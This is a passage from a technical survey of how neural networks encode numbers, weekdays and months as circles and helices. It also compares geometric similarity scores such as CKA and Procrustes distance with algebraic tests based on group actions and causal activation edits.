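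1. Run the model on a sum a + b and save its activation at a.
2. Run it on a different sum, a′ + b.
3. Replace the activation at a′ with the saved one, and measure how much this raises the score of the original answer.
4. Repeat with an approximation, such as the fitted helix, in place of the saved activation.

If the approximation works as well as the original, it contains what the model needs for the task. These are the largest effects that they found in any layer of GPT-J:

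| Task | Saved activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix was better than the nine directions in which the activations varied most. It was worse for the other three tasks, so those tasks probably use something else in the activations. Two controls strengthen the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no comparable effect, and removing the helix from the activations harmed the model about as much as removing all of the activations.

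### Does a large model use the Clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the prompt's last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to score the answers. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads reproduced about 84% of the effect of patching them all. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b substituted for the last position's activation better than 27 principal components did.

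This is good evidence that the models form a helix for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also take it as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, since they consider the answer's helix central to it. But the Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with scores for the sum, and the helices do not show that the neurons multiply sines and cosines, as the Clock requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc instead of the Clock's circle in small networks, even in a published Clock network. This is a reason for caution about the Clock in GPT-J but does not rule it out, because the small networks learned only modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb that individual neurons carry out.

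Earlier work had found waves in the number codes of language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that these waves are causally important for addition. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), neurons use low frequencies to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers use high frequencies for modular arithmetic, such as finding whether the answer is even.

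If a model represents a digit's parity separately from its exact value, its wrong digits might still have the correct parity. Bolton and colleagues tested this with multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed only chance rates, but they were also much less accurate, which may have hidden the effect. The Qwen result fits a code with period 2, but Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so they cannot tell whether such a code caused the pattern.

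### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reports circular codes for weekdays and months in several language models. The researchers asked the models questions such as which month is four months after January. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days or months formed a circle along the two directions in which the activations varied most. This held at many layers, and both models did very well on the months. GPT-2 also had circular codes but only trivial accuracy on both tasks, so a model can have the circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B can do the arithmetic by ordinary addition.

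Karkada and colleagues explain how such a circle can arise without any arithmetic. Word-embedding models learn from how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Suppose that for two months this association, C(d), depends only on the number of months d between them, and is the same in both directions. Then for any frequency k and month i,

Σ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), summed over all months j,

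where λₖ is a number that does not depend on i. The same holds for sines. In other words, the table of associations turns each wave into a multiple of itself, so the waves are its eigenvectors. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that embedding models learn the largest eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. A month's code therefore consists of points on circles with radii proportional to √λₖ.

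Karkada and colleagues found that associations between months decline roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. For a large number of evenly spaced points, this decline gives circles whose radii shrink as the frequency rises, and the second radius is between half and the full length of the first. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of language models.

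The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. For instance, if "snow" often occurs near "January" and "February", it brings their codes together even when the two months never occur in the same sentence. For sequences that do not wrap around, such as the years of history, the same theory predicts an open curve that ripples through many dimensions, although the shift symmetry breaks down at the ends.

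### Between Monday and Tuesday

The points between two days on a circle might seem to represent times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether language models use these points. They report that Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early time moves a day's code towards the previous day, and mentioning a late time moves it towards the next.

The researchers averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along it in equal steps. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's predictions little near each day and rapidly between days. The later layers were also least sensitive to small changes around the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. Moving the activation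 in a late layer changed the predictions more smoothly, which the researchers attribute to late layers representing the predicted output more than the day itself.

This pattern could come partly from the vocabulary, which has words for seven days and none for the points between them. Excluding the names of days from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

Gupta and colleagues also used prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Nearly all of the variation with time (99.8%) was outside the plane of the weekday circle. The time moved a day's code around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the code by similar amounts. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the day's code halfway to the next day had almost no effect. Late and early times were separated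 along a direction outside that plane, and moving the code in this direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

These results are consistent with an approximate action of the seven-element group of day shifts, for which equal steps would be 51.4 degrees each. They are evidence against extending that action to a continuous group in which half a step means half a day. The experiments did not test whether one fixed matrix advances every day to the next, which even the seven-element action would require.

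## Algebraic correspondence compared with geometric similarity

When a language model arranges the weekdays in a circle, the distances between their codes show that Monday is close to Tuesday, but not whether a single matrix maps every day's code to the next day's. If such a matrix exists, we can fit it on a few days and then calculate the codes of the others, or the result of taking two steps in a row. An algebraic correspondence adds these predictions to the distances, which describe only states already encoded, but neither kind of information determines the other.

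### Scores for comparing codes

Let X be a table of a network's codes, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The representational similarity matrix, K = XXᵀ, contains the dot product of every pair of codes. These dot products determine all the distances, because

‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y.

The size of K depends only on the number of inputs, so researchers can compare two networks with different numbers of neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which the previous section used to compare features before and after a transformation, does this in three steps. It subtracts each network's average code, computes the two similarity matrices, and then calculates

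CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √(tr(K_X²) tr(K_Y²)),

where tr is the trace. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. The score is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if the products cancel.

The Procrustes distance works with the codes themselves. It rotates or reflects one set of codes to bring it as close as possible to the other:

P = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

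Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead looks for weighted sums of one network's neurons that correlate with weighted sums of the other's.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty scores and classify them by the changes that do not affect them:

| Change to all of one network's codes | Similarity matrix | CKA | Procrustes distance | CCA |
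|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotate or reflect | same | same | same | same |
| multiply by one positive number | changes | same | changes | same |
| add one vector | changes | same | changes | same |
| stretch in one direction | changes | changes | changes | same |

CCA treats codes as equivalent if an invertible matrix turns one set into the other. This fits the algebra well because such a change of coordinates does not affect how transformations compose. But it makes CCA uninformative for large networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that if a network has more neurons than there are test inputs, all codes of full rank count as equivalent.

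Rotating the codes redistributes information among the neurons but changes none of these scores. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measured how closely the similarities between inputs computed from one random half of the neurons match those computed from the other half. One rotation reduced this agreement from 0.903 to almost zero while CKA stayed at 1. An algebraic description that allows any change of coordinates also cannot distinguish the original codes from the rotated ones.

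### One square, two groups

Place four codes at the corners of a square. They could represent the four positions of a dial, or the red and blue squares and circles from earlier sections:

| Code | Dial position | Object | After a quarter-turn | After changing the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | red square | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | blue square | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | blue circle | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
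| (1, −1) | 3 | red circle | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

Each code has a dot product of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite corner, whether the codes represent dial positions or objects. If we match the dial positions to the objects row by row, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

A dial with four positions and an object with two colours and two shapes can both be encoded as the four points (±1, ±1), but their symmetry groups differ. Moving the dial forward one position rotates its code by a quarter-turn, so four steps return it to the start. Changing the object's colour reverses the first sign, changing its shape reverses the second, and making either change twice restores the original code. The object's code therefore splits into two independent parts, as the definition by Higgins and colleagues requires. The dial's code can't be split into two such parts, because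 a quarter-turn moves every line in the plane.

Testing a single change may not distinguish these groups. The quarter-turn and the sign change have the same effect on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but for each of the other two codes, their results are at opposite corners from each other.

The similarity matrix narrows down the possibilities, because only eight of the 24 permutations of four codes preserve all the distances. Those eight include both the quarter-turns and the sign changes. We have to observe changes in the world to find out which of the eight correspond to them.

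### One group, three circles

The opposite can also happen. Take the numbers modulo 7 and place each number x on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 360kx/7 degrees. At frequencies 1, 2 and 3, adding 1 is a fixed rotation that returns to its start after seven steps, but the distances differ:

| Frequency k | Rotation for adding 1 | Distance from 0 to 1 | Distance from 0 to 2 | Distance from 0 to 3 |
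|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 102.9° | 1.56 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 154.3° | 1.95 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

CKA between any two of these codes is exactly 0 because the entries of their similarity matrices are waves of different frequencies, whose products sum to zero around the circle. The Procrustes distance is √14, or about 3.74, the largest possible for centred codes of this size. The CCA correlations are also all zero.

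These three codes have the same algebra in the sense that additions compose in the same way in each. They are different irreducible representations, so no change of coordinates turns one into another, but renaming the numbers does. For example, the frequency-2 code for x is the frequency-1 code for 2x.

If a network stores all three circles side by side, every pair of numbers is √7 apart, so the distances contain no information about the order of the numbers. The existence of a matrix for "add 1" is just as uninformative because, as with the lookup table in an earlier section, some matrix can carry out any given permutation of the points.

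### An offset that changes the distances

We chose the codes in these examples by hand. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can do a task equally well but have different similarity matrices because of an arbitrary choice of direction.

The simplest model has four neurons that respond to a direction θ. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, starting from an offset φ. Each neuron outputs the cosine of the angle between θ and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Whatever the offset, a linear readout can recover θ perfectly if its weights rotate with the neurons' preferred directions.

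With an offset of φ, the similarity between the codes for 0 and 90 degrees is sin φ cos φ. With no offset, the codes are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their similarity is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each direction activates two neurons equally and the two codes have one active neuron in common, so the similarity rises to 0.5. For four test directions 90 degrees apart, CKA between these two versions of the same model is about 0.82.

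To see where the difference comes from, combine each neuron with the one opposite it. The differences between opposite neurons are cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ), which together move around a circle as θ changes. The sums are |cos(θ − φ)| and |sin(θ − φ)|. The similarity of two directions θ and θ′ is therefore

½ cos(θ − θ′) + ½(|cos(θ − φ) cos(θ′ − φ)| + |sin(θ − φ) sin(θ′ − φ)|).

The first term comes from the differences and doesn't depend on the offset. The rest comes from the sums, which the readout does not use. The similarity matrix thus mixes two parts of the code, one that rotates exactly and one that has no effect on the output.

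Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also prove a general result about when this can happen. The similarity matrix for all inputs stays the same under a transformation g if and only if

f(g·x) = O(g)f(x) for every input x,

where O(g) is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection that does not depend on x.

One direction holds because rotations and reflections preserve dot products. For the other, choose inputs whose codes form a basis of the space that the codes span. If their dot products are the same before and after g, some orthogonal matrix O takes each of these codes to its transformed version. For any other input x, the transformed code f(g·x) has the same dot products with the transformed basis as Of(x), so the two can differ only by a vector perpendicular to that basis. They also have the same length, and adding a nonzero perpendicular vector to Of(x) would make it longer,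 so they are equal.

If every transformation in a group leaves the full similarity matrix unchanged, then the encoder is equivariant and the group acts on the codes through orthogonal matrices. An encoder can also be equivariant when the group acts through other matrices, such as those that shift codes around an ellipse, but the similarity matrix can then change.

The four-neuron code fails a stricter test because its rotations do not act linearly on the whole code. If the offset is zero, a matrix that turns the direction by 45 degrees must take (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). Applying it twice to the first code gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), but the true code for 90 degrees is (0, 1, 0, 0). The linear readout still gives the right direction, since both codes have the same differences between opposite neurons. The exact linear action exists only in the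 part of the code that the readout uses, so the example does not show an algebraic test succeeding on the whole code where a geometric one fails.

A small set of test inputs can also hide the effect of the offset. With test directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, offsets of 30 and 60 degrees give identical similarity matrices. But the similarity between directions of 30 and 75 degrees is 0.71 with the 30-degree offset and 0.84 with the 60-degree offset.

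The effect shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows, provided that each still responds to half of all directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth calculate that the similarity between directions 90 degrees apart, relative to a direction's similarity with itself, varies by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. The effect remains large if the neurons respond to narrower ranges. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, continued training gathered 15 neurons into four perpendicular directions, and the arrangement kept rotating, which changed the similarity matrix. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

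They then trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between pictures 25 degrees apart correlated with the size of the offset (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as their offsets moved apart (r = −0.91). These results support the theory well because they show that the offset affects the scores even when the neurons' responses are irregular and noisy.

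These results are weaker evidence about large pretrained networks. CKA also changed with the starting orientation of the pictures in ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth claim only that such effects can exist in these networks. Their proof that the offset has no effect on performance assumes that all orientations are equally common and that the task treats them alike. Neither condition holds for an object classifier trained mostly on upright pictures.

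### Features of unequal size

Distances between codes can also differ across networks because the networks devote different amounts of variance to each feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard one was the sum of four others modulo 2. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the codes formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible.

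This bias affected comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features. An idealised example shows how unequal sizes can have this effect. Let each feature be 1 or −1, independently:

| Network | Code |
|---|---|
| A | (3 × easy, hard) |
| B | (easy, 3 × hard) |
| C | (easy) |

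A and B contain the same two features, but CKA between them is only 18/82, or 0.22. CKA between A and C is 0.99, although C lacks the hard feature. In each of A and B, the four codes form a rectangle, and changing either feature reverses the sign of one coordinate. The sizes of the features affect the distances between codes but not how the changes compose.

To test whether the networks used these features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between codes with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without affecting its answer about the other. Smaller changes were enough for the hard feature, so it mattered just as much to the output as the easy one, despite its smaller share of the variance.

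Features that are easier to learn do not always take up more of a representation's variance. In ResNets that classified single objects, shape took up more of the variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour faster. A feature's share of the variance depends on the architecture and training as well as the feature's difficulty, so it is a poor guide to the feature's importance.

### What distances are good for

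Differences in distance can still affect the next layer. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how similar the outputs of linear readouts are, averaged over many possible tasks.

Suppose that a task assigns a target value to each input, and let z be the list of these values. With a penalty on the size of its weights, the best readout from the centred codes X has weights proportional to Xᵀz. Its output is therefore proportional to XXᵀz, or K_X z. For a second network, it is K_Y z. If the targets are uncorrelated and equally variable, the average dot product of the two outputs is proportional to

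tr(K_X K_Y),

which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator normalises it.

A CKA of 0 between the circles at frequencies 1 and 2 reflects a real difference between them. A linear readout from either circle can produce only waves of that circle's frequency. Each circle gives every number its own point, but a network would need a non-linear step to get from one circle to the other.

Harvey and colleagues also relate CKA-type scores to the Procrustes distance. After suitable normalisation, if the Procrustes distance between two sets of codes is small, their readouts must be similar on average over random targets. The readouts can also be similar when the distance is large, particularly if the codes differ in many directions. But this average is a poor guide to any particular task, as the network with a small but essential hard feature illustrates.

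Distances also predict the effects of noise. A small error is most likely to turn 0 into one of its nearest neighbours, which are 1 and 6 on the frequency-1 circle and 2 and 5 on the frequency-3 circle. Addition is a rotation on both circles, so we could not predict these mistakes from knowing only that additions compose correctly.

Many comparisons involve no known group to test. For example, researchers may want to know whether a vision model and a language model organise photographs and their captions in similar ways. They can compare the distances among the photographs with those among the captions without specifying any transformation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, predicts that such models become more alike as they grow.

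In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size distorts this comparison. With a fixed number of inputs, wider networks get higher CKA scores even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among them is also higher by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs many times and compared the real score with the shuffled ones.

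After this correction, the growth in similarity scores such as CKA largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched significantly in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. This is useful evidence of shared organisation, but we can't infer from it how a change to a photograph should change its code.

### Predictions and causal tests

An algebraic claim predicts the effects of changes that were not used to construct it, so it can be wrong in ways that a list of distances cannot.

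The matrix for a transformation should also work on states it wasn't fitted on. For example, a matrix fitted on red squares and circles should also change the colour of a triangle.

Editing a code with the matrix for h and then the matrix for g should have the same effect as applying the matrix for gh. For rotations in three dimensions, reversing the order should usually give a different result. Exact matrices compose automatically, so in practice this check shows how errors build up and whether the edited codes stay close to ones the network produces.

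If a model encodes shape and colour in separate subspaces, the codes for two shapes in two colours form a parallelogram, so the codes for any three combinations determine the code for the fourth, unseen combination.

In the grid world with 12 columns, 12 rows and 12 colours, one code and the matrices for three basic moves are enough to predict the codes of all 1,728 states. The similarity matrix for the same states covers 1,492,128 pairs of different states, and filling it in directly requires encoding every state.

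Comparing predicted codes with real ones does not show whether the network uses the structure. A circle may be a by-product of regularities in the training text. This could be the case in GPT-2, which has circles for weekdays and months but cannot do calendar arithmetic. Correct answers do not establish the structure either, because small networks can add correctly using either a torus, on which the full group of shifts can act, or a disc, on which it cannot.

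The test is therefore to change the activations and let the rest of the network run. If the matrix for "one month later" is right and the network uses it, applying the matrix to the code for March should produce the answers for April, and applying it again should produce the answers for May. The answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. Lampinen and colleagues ran a simple version of this test, in which they changed one answer and checked that the other stayed the same, but they did not test edits in sequence.

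Such a test also needs to measure the output, since Sun's random matrix scored well on a purely geometric measure but ruined the networks' behaviour. Conversely, the two 45-degree edits in the four-neuron model gave an incorrect code but the correct direction, because the error was confined to the sums of opposite neurons. Setting those sums to zero would not change the output, but removing the differences between opposite neurons would destroy it.

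Even a successful edit is evidence only about the task the network already performs. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves that two tasks can have identical activations but require perpendicular changes to the output layer during training. Neither distances nor group actions computed from those activations could distinguish them.
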